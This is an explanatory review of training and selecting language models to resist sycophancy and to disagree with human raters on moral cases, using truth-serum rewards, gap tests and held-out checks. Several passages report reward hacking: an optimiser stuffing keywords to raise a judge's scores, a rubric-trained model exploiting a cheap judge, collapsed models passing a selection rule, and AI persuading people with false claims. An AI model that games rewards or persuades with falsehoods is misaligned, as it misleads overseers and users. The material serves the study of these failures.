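Mytsyk and colleagues turned the truth serum into a training reward by using many replies from one model in place of a group of people. For each question, SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, gave 64 replies to the same prompt, each containing a true or false answer and a predicted percentage. The training program scored the replies as if each came from a different person, then made the model more likely to give the replies that scored higher than the rest of the group.

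The purpose was to reduce sycophancy. The 1,000 questions were factual, and every training prompt began with a remark by a user with an opinion about the answer. For example, one user claims to live in Yangon and says it is the capital of Myanmar, but the capital is Naypyidaw.

The 64 replies differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. Mytsyk and colleagues treat each reply as a respondent with a private opinion drawn from the model's overall belief. They argue that a single reply can't reveal how often the model would give each answer, so those frequencies still have to be predicted. Treating replies as respondents is a modelling assumption, and the replies are less independent than 64 people would be, because the same weights produce every reply and can shift all the predictions at once.

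Such a shift does not earn reward the way shading does. Suppose training lowered all 64 predictions in the earlier example from 40% to 10%. The reward for each "wrong" reply would rise from 0.32 to 1.04, but the reward for each "not wrong" reply would fall from −0.49 to −1.56, and the total would still be zero. Each update compares replies only with others in the same group, so the model gets no credit for shifting all its predictions together.

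A shared error can still determine which answer the training favours. Suppose the same 60% answered "wrong", but all 64 replies had predicted 70% instead of 40%. "Not wrong" would then be the surprisingly common answer, with an information score of about 0.29 against −0.15 for "wrong", so the reward would favour the opposite answer even though the replies' answers hadn't changed. In a group of 64 people, individual errors would partly average out.

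The prediction score is supposed to correct shared errors by favouring the more accurate replies in each group. Until it does, the information score may favour sycophantic answers. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise briefly before it fell. Sycophancy rose early in four of their five truth-serum runs on SmolLM3, but they ran each setting only once, so the rise could be noise.

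Mytsyk and colleagues' main theorem is that, in a large group, replies that follow the user earn less on average across many questions than replies that report the model's own belief. Following the user can still earn more on individual questions. Suppose that nearly all replies predict an even split, but 90% of the model's honest answers agree with the user. Always siding with the user then earns an information score of 0.59, while honest reporting earns 0.37. On a question where only 10% of the honest answers agree with the user, siding with the user earns −1.61, while honest reporting again earns 0.37. If the two questions are equally common, honest reporting averages 0.37 and siding with the user averages −0.51. They don't claim to have proved that training will reduce sycophancy.

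They also prove that no other shared rule for answering can earn a higher information score than honesty, but one dishonest rule earns the same score. If every reply reverses its answer and the predictions adjust to match, the pattern of surprises stays the same. A model that approved of cruelty and condemned kindness could therefore score as well as one that sincerely reported the opposite verdicts.

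Mytsyk and colleagues expect a model to stay near honesty during training because an ordinary assistant starts there and reversing only some answers earns less. A model that reversed half of its answers at random would have an expected information score of zero. This protection may be weaker for a model that gap training has already taught to contradict the majority, since it could start closer to the reversed answers.

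### What the training did

The researchers tested the trained model on 100 questions, with and without the user's remark, and counted how often the remark changed the model's answer. With both scores in the reward, the share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the remark rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it stayed about the same, at 97% before and 95% after.

They also trained the same model with other combinations of the two scores, and with a reward for correct answers. The flip rate was 23% before training in every case.

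| Reward | Flips after training | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, equal weights | 4% | 80% → 93% |
| Both scores, prediction counted double | 2% | 78% → 94% |
| Both scores, information counted double | 9% | 78% → 90% |
| Prediction score alone | 9% | 78% → 89% |
| Information score alone | 47% | 78% → 49% |
| Correct answers alone | 5% | 78% → 95% |

The truth serum did about as well as the reward for correct answers, which needs an answer key. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples cut flips to 1% with roughly one eightieth of the compute, so the truth serum is most attractive where no labels exist, as in contested moral cases.

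Training on the information score alone made the model much worse. Its accuracy fell 29 points with the ordinary prompt, which asks only for an answer. With the prompt used in training, which also asks for a prediction, the model collapsed onto a single answer. Its accuracy was 49% both with and without the user's remark, about what it would get by always giving the same answer on a set with equal numbers of true and false statements.

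Without the prediction score, all replies that give the same answer earn the same amount, whatever they predict, so nothing keeps the predictions accurate. Suppose replies keep predicting that 40% will answer "wrong" while the actual share grows from 60% to 95%. The information score for "wrong" rises from 0.41 to 0.87, and the score for "not wrong" falls from −0.41 to −2.48. The common answer's advantage therefore grows as it becomes more common. Once every reply gives the same answer with equally confident predictions, they all earn the same amount, so training has no difference in reward to act on.

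The rule for choosing which version of the model to keep did not detect the collapse. It used no answer key and selected the version with the fewest flips on a separate set of questions, provided that at least 90% of the answers were readable. A model that always gives the same answer never flips, so the collapsed model counted as free of sycophancy.

Microsoft's Phi-3 also collapsed, even though it was trained with both scores, and the rule again selected a collapsed version. The researchers overrode the rule and chose an earlier version based on accuracy, which required the answer key that the method is meant to do without.

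The results also varied between models. Mytsyk and colleagues trained five open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Under the ordinary prompt, flips fell by 19 percentage points for SmolLM3 and by 9 for the hand-picked version of Phi-3, but rose by 1 to 3 points for Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Qwen3 had little room to improve, since it flipped on only 10% of questions before training. Each setting was run only once, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but the improvement on SmolLM3 is clearly not typical of all five models.

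### Which part of the method helps

Why the prediction score worked on its own is hard to explain, because it doesn't depend on which answer a reply gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two possibilities but test neither. The training prompt described a reward for answers more common than expected, which may have changed the model's answers even when they didn't affect the reward. Or replies that gave the majority answer may also have predicted the group more accurately, so rewarding good predictions indirectly rewarded that answer.

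They also tried three related rewards, but the results did not match the strength of the proofs behind them. Robust BTS, Witkowski and Parkes's version of the truth serum, rewards honesty in groups as small as three and compares each reply with two others instead of the whole group. Training with it raised SmolLM3's flips by 11 points, while a randomised version left them almost unchanged.

The Peer Truth Serum, which has a weaker guarantee and doesn't require a prediction, cut flips by 15 points and raised accuracy under pressure by 14 points. It rewards a reply for matching another reply, and the reward is larger if the model has rarely given that answer before. For example, a match on an answer that made up 20% of past replies to a question gets four times the reward of a match on an answer that made up 80%.

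Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this bonus for rarer answers reduces sycophancy. Both successful truth serums include such a bonus, while the two unsuccessful ones don't. But the unsuccessful ones also give noisier rewards, since they compare each reply with two others instead of all 64. The conjecture also doesn't explain why the prediction score helped by itself.

If the conjecture is right, these experiments offer little support for rewarding a gap between a model's answer and its forecast. The Peer Truth Serum worked without any forecast, so its success can't have come from rewarding such a gap.

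An earlier study, *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023), also found some value in surprisingly likely answers, without asking models to forecast anything. It divided the probability a model gave each possible answer after the question by the probability the model gave it after a question mark alone. Suppose the question asks which Dutch city is the seat of government, and a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 0.5 and The Hague 0.3. If their probabilities after the question mark alone are 0.1 and 0.01, Amsterdam scores 5 and The Hague scores 30. The division removes the advantage Amsterdam gets from being mentioned more often.

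Goel tried this with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points overall and by up to 70 in some categories, but in other cases it didn't help or reduced accuracy. Goel used the ratio to choose among listed answers, not as a training reward, so the models could not adapt to it. Goel also limits the claim to questions with clearly correct and incorrect answers.

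### What carries over to moral gaps

Mytsyk and colleagues didn't test moral verdicts directly, but some of their dialogues came close. In one set, a user pressed the model over five turns to endorse a stereotype, such as that engineers are nerdy. Training with both scores raised the average number of turns before SmolLM3 gave in from 3.5 to 4.6. Part of this gain came from better formatting, because dialogues with unreadable answers fell from 21 to 4 out of 80. The right answer was also "false" every time, so a model that had learned to always answer "false" would have scored perfectly.

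Another set used contested questions, such as whether schools should require the Pledge of Allegiance every day. It measured only whether the model kept its first answer, not whether that answer was good, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

If a reward for moral gaps compares answers with predictions, removing the score for accurate predictions can ruin the answers as well as the predictions. The evidence is a single run on a small model with factual questions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the questions being factual.

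Mytsyk and colleagues suggest detecting a collapse without an answer key by looking at the spread of a model's answers across many questions. A developer could do this with a set of acts, half of them clearly wrong and half clearly acceptable, since a model that condemned everything would misjudge half of the set.

The training reward doesn't carry over, because it trains the model to forecast its own replies instead of people's. The prompt asked what percentage of "people on Earth" would say "true", but the reward compared that prediction with the model's own 64 replies. Mytsyk and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation. The percentages of people and of model replies saying "true" may often be similar on factual questions, but a moral gap exists only where they differ.

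Suppose a model answers "wrong" in 90% of its replies and correctly predicts that 30% of raters will agree. Forecasting the true 30% earns a prediction score of −0.79, while forecasting 90% earns zero. Training would therefore move the forecast towards the model's own verdict, and the gap between the two would disappear even though the model and the raters really did disagree.

One group of replies from the training shows how this could happen. Asked whether people from Cape Verde are lazy, the model said "false" in 62 of 64 replies, but two of the replies that the researchers reproduce predicted that 57% and 60% of people would say "true". If these predictions are read as forecasts of raters' verdicts, they differ widely from the model's own verdict. Whether or not they were right about people, the prediction score was higher for replies that predicted almost nobody would say "true", because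 almost none of the model's own replies did.

A developer could fix the mismatch by asking the model how often it would give each answer itself and scoring that prediction against its own replies. The information score would then show whether the model calls an act wrong more often than it predicted. This may help reduce sycophancy, but it wouldn't measure disagreement with human raters. The forecast of their verdicts would still need its own question and poll.

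The truth serum could instead use human respondents, as Prelec intended. The developer would ask 63 raters for their verdicts and their predictions of each other's verdicts, then add the model as the 64th respondent. The model could then hardly move the benchmark by distorting its forecast. But it would get almost no reward for a disagreement that everyone expects. If 30% of raters call an act wrong and the raters predicted 30%, both verdicts have an information score close to zero, however good the model's reasons for dissenting.

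The model could still earn a reward without having a view of its own. Suppose 30% of raters call an act wrong, but the raters predicted only 20%. "Wrong" then earns about 0.41 and "not wrong" about −0.13. A mirror model that can forecast both the raters' verdicts and their predictions would answer "wrong", contradicting the majority, regardless of its own verdict. Prelec's argument for honesty assumes that respondents learn about the group partly from their own opinions. A model that can already forecast people's answers doesn't need its own opinion for this, so the better it forecasts the raters, the weaker its incentive under the truth serum to report its own verdict.

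## Choosing between models by their gaps

A developer who distrusts every reward for the gap can leave the gap out of training and use it only to choose among finished models. This is milder because it doesn't change the models. If one in 10,000 candidate models is of a certain kind, choosing the best of 20 will pick that kind at most 0.2% of the time, even if that kind always has the widest gap, whereas training has no such limit. Choosing by the gap still introduces a bias, because the model with the widest measured gap is likely to be one whose gap was overestimated.

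### The luckiest of twenty models

Suppose 20 models all have a true average gap of 0.10, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 because the developer can test only a limited number of cases. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of the 20 errors will average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the top model's measured gap would be about 0.137 on average. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. With 5 models the top measured gap would average about 0.123, and with 100 about 0.150.

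Real models would also differ in their true gaps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for scores that combine a true value with independent noise. When both are normally distributed, the true value accounts for the same share of a high score's lead over the average as it does of the variance. Suppose models' gaps differ for three reasons, each with a standard deviation of 0.02: real disagreement with the raters, a lasting tendency to misjudge the raters, and luck in the draw of cases. The top model of 20 would then show a gap of about 0.165. On fresh cases the luck would disappear and the gap would fall to about 0.143. If the misjudgements average zero across the models, only about 0.122 of that would be real disagreement. Retesting the model wouldn't reveal its lasting misjudgement, so finding it would require polling the raters.

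Similar candidates inflate the top score less. If the 20 models are variants of one model and are scored on the same cases, they will mostly be lucky on the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the part of the error that differs from model to model has half the standard deviation of the whole error, and the top score in the first example falls from 0.137 to about 0.119.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) work out this effect for public leaderboards, where a company can privately test many versions of a model and submit the best. They use 27 versions as their reference because Meta tested that many variants of Llama 4 before one release. Depending on how similar the versions are, a company that tested 27 needs the same margin over a competitor as one that tested 5 to 19 independent models.

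When ranking models, the similarity between their overall scores matters, and it can be much lower than the similarity between their answers to single questions. In one family of five small models, the typical correlation was about 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 between overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to two tests, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319, and the smaller test produced about 91% of the random variation. A gap score that gives equal weight to several moral topics would have the same weakness, because luck on a topic with only a few cases could decide which model ranks first.

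Many leaderboard rankings lack statistical support even without hidden versions. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model outperforms the next one down, and found that 391 lacked such support before any allowance for selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated private testing on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of replies. For a family of models with an average score of 1200, privately testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

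### What it means to pass a gap test

Instead of picking the model with the widest gap, a developer could set a pass mark. The chance that a passing model is a better judge than the raters then depends on how rare such models are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are better judges, and that 60% of them pass, compared with 20% of the other 950. Then 30 better judges and 190 other models pass, so a passing model has a 14% chance of being a better judge. That is nearly three times the 5% chance for a candidate picked at random, but it is still low.

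If developers then adjust the other 950 candidates until 60% of them pass, 570 pass alongside the same 30 better judges, and the chance that a passing candidate is a better judge falls back to 5%. These percentages are also invented, since nobody has measured how often better judges pass such a test.

Some alignment researchers use similar arithmetic to argue that using a test to reject finished models is different in kind from training models to pass it. In their example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce a good model, and the test correctly classifies 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones. Of 1,000 models, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and a bad model needs only a slight change to pass, training will probably make that change. A model that passes then has little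 more than the original 10% chance of being good. If the developer throws away each model that fails and starts again from another randomly chosen idea, the chance is still 50%.

They concede that this helps little when good models are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are good and a good model is twice as likely to pass as a bad one, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good. They also acknowledge that developers usually base their next idea on what scored well rather than drawing it at random, and that this brings back some of the pressure of training.

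The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent, but one team's ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that half of its candidates are good and that none are, and uses the same 90% test. If the first candidate passes, it has a 75% chance of being good. If ten candidates fail and the eleventh passes, its chance of being good is only about 1%, because ten failures make it very likely that none of the candidates are good. If the developer reports the pass but not the failures, the result looks far better than it is.

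Other researchers reply that training on a test can sometimes be worthwhile. The odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is 9 in the example above. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of good models from 10% to 40% but cuts the ratio from 9 to 3. A model that passes then has a 67% chance of being good, up from 50% without training. If the ratio falls to 1, the chance is only 40%. Whether to train on a test therefore depends on whether training improves the models more than it weakens the test, and these researchers would train on some measures and save others for testing.

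There is a strong case against training models to widen the gap between their own verdicts and the human verdicts they predict. Rewarding a wide gap favours extreme verdicts whatever the model's sincere view, so there is little reason to expect it to produce many more good judges. Settled moral questions are better suited to training because they have agreed answers. A developer could train on those and use gaps on contested cases only to test the resulting models.

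### How repeated selection becomes training

Suppose a developer picks the best of 20 models, makes 20 variants of the winner and picks again. Each round can make a favoured kind of model up to 20 times as common among the winners, or up to 8,000 times after three rounds and 3.2 million times after five. A habit that would otherwise appear in one model in a million could then appear in nearly every winner, as long as small variations can produce it gradually. Dog breeders change a breed in the same way, by choosing among the puppies they have.

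*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that repeatedly rewrote a prompt to raise a judge model's scores. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser added an instruction to start every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the preamble added nothing of substance. A developer who tuned prompts for a wide gap might similarly end up with a prompt that tells the model to answer as a moral reformer.

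In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways in which a search that reuses one test set accepts changes that don't help. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones. Testing over many rounds gives useless changes more chances to score well by luck. And because earlier results shape later candidates, those candidates gradually adapt to the particular cases in the set. Using fresh cases in every round would prevent only this adaptation.

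Their method, REUSE, returns to the search only which candidate it accepted, if any. With eight candidates in each of five rounds, there are at most 9⁵ = 59,049 possible sequences of decisions, few enough for a statistical correction to cover them all. REUSE divides a permitted chance of error, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise, so later changes have to meet a stricter standard.

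To test REUSE, Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies types of forest, with up to eight changes a round across 200 rounds. Under the existing methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement on held-out data. Under REUSE, every accepted change brought a real improvement, and the final program performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

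The stricter standard makes small improvements harder to detect. Suppose a developer uses 500 cases to compare the yes/no gaps of two models, and their results differ on 20% of the cases. By Sun and colleagues' formula, with eight candidates and a 5% chance of error, the method can reliably detect an increase of about 8 percentage points in the first round. By the tenth round, after three accepted changes, the increase has to be about 14 points. Even then, the method guarantees only that the gap is wider on cases of this kind.

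Detailed results make it easier for developers to tune models to a benchmark. Developers often reuse a single-score benchmark without much harm, perhaps because they respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has many criteria and therefore many kinds of best result. Publishing separate gaps for medicine, family life and the treatment of animals, each in several countries, would give developers many more results to tune against than one overall gap.

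### How far optimisation can go before it does harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the true goal responds as optimisation gets stronger. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised replies for the smaller models' scores and checked them with the large one. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward gained, R, closely followed

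R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared, although the smaller model's score is still rising. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

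The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the distance d is its square root. This distance is about 1.4 for the best of 20 and about 3.2 for the best of 60,000, so 3,000 times as many candidates only slightly more than double it. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), and moved much further from the original model. But at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. So selection is milder because picking from a modest number of candidates applies little pressure, not because it is a safer form of optimisation in itself. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger n makes it easier to find replies that exploit a flawed reward model.

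Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the best achievable true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. In their experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, that 500-fold increase raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 40%. Optimising beyond what the data supports risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The experiments used best-of-n with up to 8,192 replies and an idealised calculation of what reinforcement learning would produce, so they didn't train a language model against the reward.

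In that research, more data brings the learned reward closer to the true one. Measuring the gap on more cases makes the measurement more precise but doesn't make the gap a better measure of judgement. Even with a million cases, a developer who chooses the model with the widest gap could release a contrarian.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, rewarded each reply for meeting a list of criteria, and three stronger models later checked the same replies. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly counted as met. The share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

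On HealthBench, a separate medical test, this model peaked at step 200 of training and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not reveal this decline, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it. With a better judge, the stronger models rejected 15% to 28% of newly credited criteria, and that share did not trend upward. The HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

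The better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong models preferred the trained model's replies when they judged by the listed criteria, but preferred the original model's when they judged without the list. The trained model's replies were more complete, but less accurate and less concise. A similar problem could arise even if a developer measured the gap perfectly, because a model can disagree with raters more often while its reasons get worse.

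*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to detect this kind of failure. Every 20 training steps, it scores replies with both the training judge and the stronger one. If one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, a fixed bias in either judge can't explain the difference, because it would shift all of that judge's scores in the same direction. A developer choosing models over several rounds could similarly track the gap alongside a measure not used in the choice, such as how verdicts respond to a fact that clearly makes an act easier to excuse. If the gap keeps widening while those responses get worse, the developer should stop.

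Restarting from the original language model may also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of collecting new preferences, retraining the reward model and optimising the language model. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimisation.

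### When developers compete on a published gap

Developers may also compete with each other, as they might if an independent body published gap scores and the highest score attracted press coverage. Research on forecasting contests shows that a single prize can make people misreport even when the scoring rule favours honesty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9, and the better squared-error score wins. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they report 0.91 instead, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

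Contestants do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best choice in all circumstances. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do just as well as the honest one.

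*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem may persist even when a contest covers many events, contrary to what many people assumed. A contestant who is behind may exaggerate, because a more variable score gives a better chance of catching up. A contestant who is far ahead may hedge. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance, and the others know nothing and say 50%. With at least 32 events, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 70% than by staying close to the truth. But two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is sufficiently unsure of what the other will report.

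Lotteries can restore honesty. For a single event, Witkowski and colleagues give each of n contestants a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

In the example above, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.9% chance by reporting 0.91. But no contestant's chance can exceed 2/n, so with 20 contestants the best one wins at most 10% of the time. When there are many independent events, holding a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most solves this problem.

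*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) analyses a lottery that needs fewer events but makes contestants only approximately honest. Each contestant's chance of winning grows exponentially with their total score. With 20 contestants and about 320,000 nearly independent events, the paper's theorem guarantees a 95% chance of picking someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. If each event belongs to a group of five that strongly affect each other, the number required rises 25-fold, to about 8 million. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the theorem has to cover very unfavourable cases. Still, moral cases that share a theme would provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases.

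Developers could use such a lottery to compare forecasts of what raters will say, because polls provide outcomes to score the forecasts against. But the lottery wouldn't make models' own moral verdicts honest. If the gap replaced the accuracy score, a developer could still raise its chance of winning by exaggerating its model's verdicts to widen the gap.

If a score measures only the gap, both leading and trailing developers gain from more extreme verdicts. If it also penalises inaccurate forecasts, a developer's best strategy again depends on its position. A developer who is far behind might gamble by forecasting that most raters will reject its model's verdicts in closely divided cases. The leader might keep its forecasts close to those of its competitors. A body that publishes gaps could reduce this competition by reporting only whether each gap exceeds a fixed level, without ranking the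 models. Given Yang and Chen's results, readers would lose little, because the order of neighbouring models is often meaningless.

### Sealed cases, few looks and a limit on rounds

A developer who still wants to use the gap for selection should choose a model on one set of cases and measure the winner on a second set that the team has never seen. In the example of 20 equally good models, the winner's average gap would fall from 0.137 on the first set to 0.10 on the second. The difference can be large in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a judge tuned on 15 directories of code matched human labels 80% of the time on those but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a team with few cases split them repeatedly, choosing on one part and measuring on the other, and then combine the results.

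The team building the models should test them on the sealed set as rarely as possible and receive only a pass or a fail. Whoever holds the set should record every attempt, since a pass after ten failures means much less than a pass on the first try. This person shouldn't report to the team, because a scored example or a remark about which topics went badly is enough for the team to start tuning its models to the set.

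Each new round needs fresh cases that differ from the old ones in substance, not just wording, because the model may already have adapted to the old ones. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 across cases, estimating its average with a standard error of 0.02 takes 225 independent cases, so ten rounds would take 2,250. The developer can move used cases into the open set and still use them to help choose candidates.

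Developers still need to limit the number of rounds when they use fresh cases. If each round has a 5% chance of accepting a model that is no better than the current one, the chance of at least one such mistake is 40% over ten rounds and 64% over twenty. A developer who plans ten rounds can keep the total below 5% by allowing each a 0.5% chance of error, but has to fix the number of rounds in advance. If no model passes within the limit, the developer shouldn't lower the pass mark or add another round, because the failures are evidence that the candidates may all lack the quality the test measures.

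These precautions deal with luck and with tuning to particular cases, but a model can still pass every round because of a flaw in the measure, as the collapsed models did in the truth-serum experiments. The developer should reserve at least one different kind of check for the final model, such as a poll that compares its forecasts with real raters' verdicts. The developer should not use the result to choose among further candidates.

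## Can a disagreement be shown to be better judgment?

An accurate forecast shows that a model knew it was disagreeing with the raters, but it doesn't show that the model was right. Suppose a model condemns parents who secretly track their adult daughter's phone and forecasts that 30% of raters will condemn them too. A poll then finds that 31% do. A model with excellent judgment could produce those numbers, but so could one fixated on privacy. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence about whether the verdict is right.

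Without an answer key, evidence that the model's judgment is better has to be indirect. A developer could look at how the model handles cases that have an agreed answer, whether raters come to agree with it, how well it would have judged old disputes, whether other models agree with it, and how good its reasons are.

### Cases on which the raters are right

A developer can plant some cases on which careful people agree that the raters are right. If the model contradicts the raters on one of these cases, the disagreement is a false gap. The model's false-gap rate is the share of planted cases on which it contradicts the raters.

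Agreement among a few annotators is not enough to choose the planted cases. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes how the ETHICS benchmark, a set of over 130,000 moral scenarios, excluded ambiguous ones by requiring, for example, four of five annotators to agree. But if opinion on a case is evenly split, five people chosen at random will still reach that threshold three times in eight. A separate group should therefore study each planted case at length and reach its answer without seeing the raters' verdicts.

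The planted cases also shouldn't all be obvious. If they all concern cruelty, a model can agree with the raters on cruelty and contradict them everywhere else. A better planted case divides the raters because some of them make a mistake that careful readers can spot. Suppose a pharmacist refuses to fill a prescription for a man in pain, and the text mentions in passing that the dose is ten times the usual one. The 35% of raters who overlook the dose call the refusal wrong, but careful readers agree with the other 65%, who don't. A model that only predicts how raters will split would treat this as a contested case.

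Suppose the model shows a false gap on 8 of 200 planted cases, or 4%, and contradicts the raters on 60 of 300 contested ones. If it also made mistakes on 4% of the contested cases, about 12 of those 60 disagreements would be mistakes. The real number is probably higher, because contested cases are harder. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a model with an actual false-gap rate of 3% would show no false gaps in 100 planted cases about 5% of the time.

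A high false-gap rate can expose a bad judge, but a low rate only rules out blanket contrarianism. A mirror model that copies the raters would also pass, because it never shows a false gap. The test also weakens once planted cases enter training, because the model can learn whatever sets them apart, such as a stray number in the text. The developer then needs new sealed cases.

### Asking the raters again after they read the arguments

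Raters often answer quickly, and their first verdict may not be the one they would reach after some thought. A developer could test this by randomly assigning some raters to read only the case and others to also read the best reasons on both sides. If 31% of the first group and 50% of the second condemn the parents who track their daughter's phone, the model's dissent seems to have predicted how raters' verdicts would shift once they considered those reasons.

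But the raters may have changed their minds because the arguments were persuasive, and persuasive arguments can be bad ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much skilled persuasion can change people's opinions. In their first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who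 talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. The number of claims mattered much more than their accuracy. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

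Showing raters both sides at equal length should reduce this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard only one side, and the arguments were about policy rather than individual moral cases, so their figures don't measure how much persuasion would remain. Some would probably remain, because one side may have the better writer. Even at human speed and length, AI matched debaters who moved opinion by 9.7 points.

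A developer can measure part of the problem by adding two groups of raters, each of which reads only one side. Suppose 50% condemn the parents after reading the case against them, 15% after reading the case for them, and 31% after reading both. The raters are then following whatever text they are given, and the model's dissent has gained no support. The developer can also commission skilled arguments for the wrong answer on planted cases. If those arguments shift raters' verdicts as much as the arguments for the model's contested verdicts do, the shift is weak evidence that the model is right.

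Asking people again months later would filter out passing effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants after 5 to 10 months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. A change of mind that lasts is stronger evidence of better judgment, but one that fades may still have been right, since people can forget good reasons as easily as bad ones.

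Training on this test would make it much less useful. A model rewarded when raters come round to its verdict can earn that reward by writing persuasive reasons. Even if other people write the reasons, the model can pick verdicts that are easy to argue for. It would then be another mirror model, predicting which disagreements will please the raters who are persuaded.

### Disputes in which opinion later moved

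A developer could instead describe an old moral dispute to the model as people saw it at the time. The model would give its own verdict and predict what most people thought then, and the developer would check whether opinion later moved towards the model's verdict. As with balanced training against sycophancy, the disputes must include some in which the majority kept its view, so that the model can't score well by always contradicting the majority.

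The difficulty is that the model's training data contain the outcome. A model asked to judge the slave trade as if it were 1780 has read about abolition, and telling it to ignore this won't remove the knowledge. A new model trained only on text from before 1780 wouldn't have it. But far less text exists from that period, and a good result would be evidence about the new model's judgment, not the judgment of the model the developer wants to release. The developer could also record that model's verdicts on current disputes, but might have to wait decades to learn the outcomes.

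A change in opinion isn't always an improvement. In the early twentieth century, many American states passed laws that allowed compulsory sterilisation, and much educated opinion supported them. A test in 1930 that scored models by whether opinion had moved towards their views would have rewarded a model for endorsing sterilisation in 1900. Such a test assumes that the latest opinion is the best one, and someone who trusts current opinion that much has little reason to want a model that disagrees with it.

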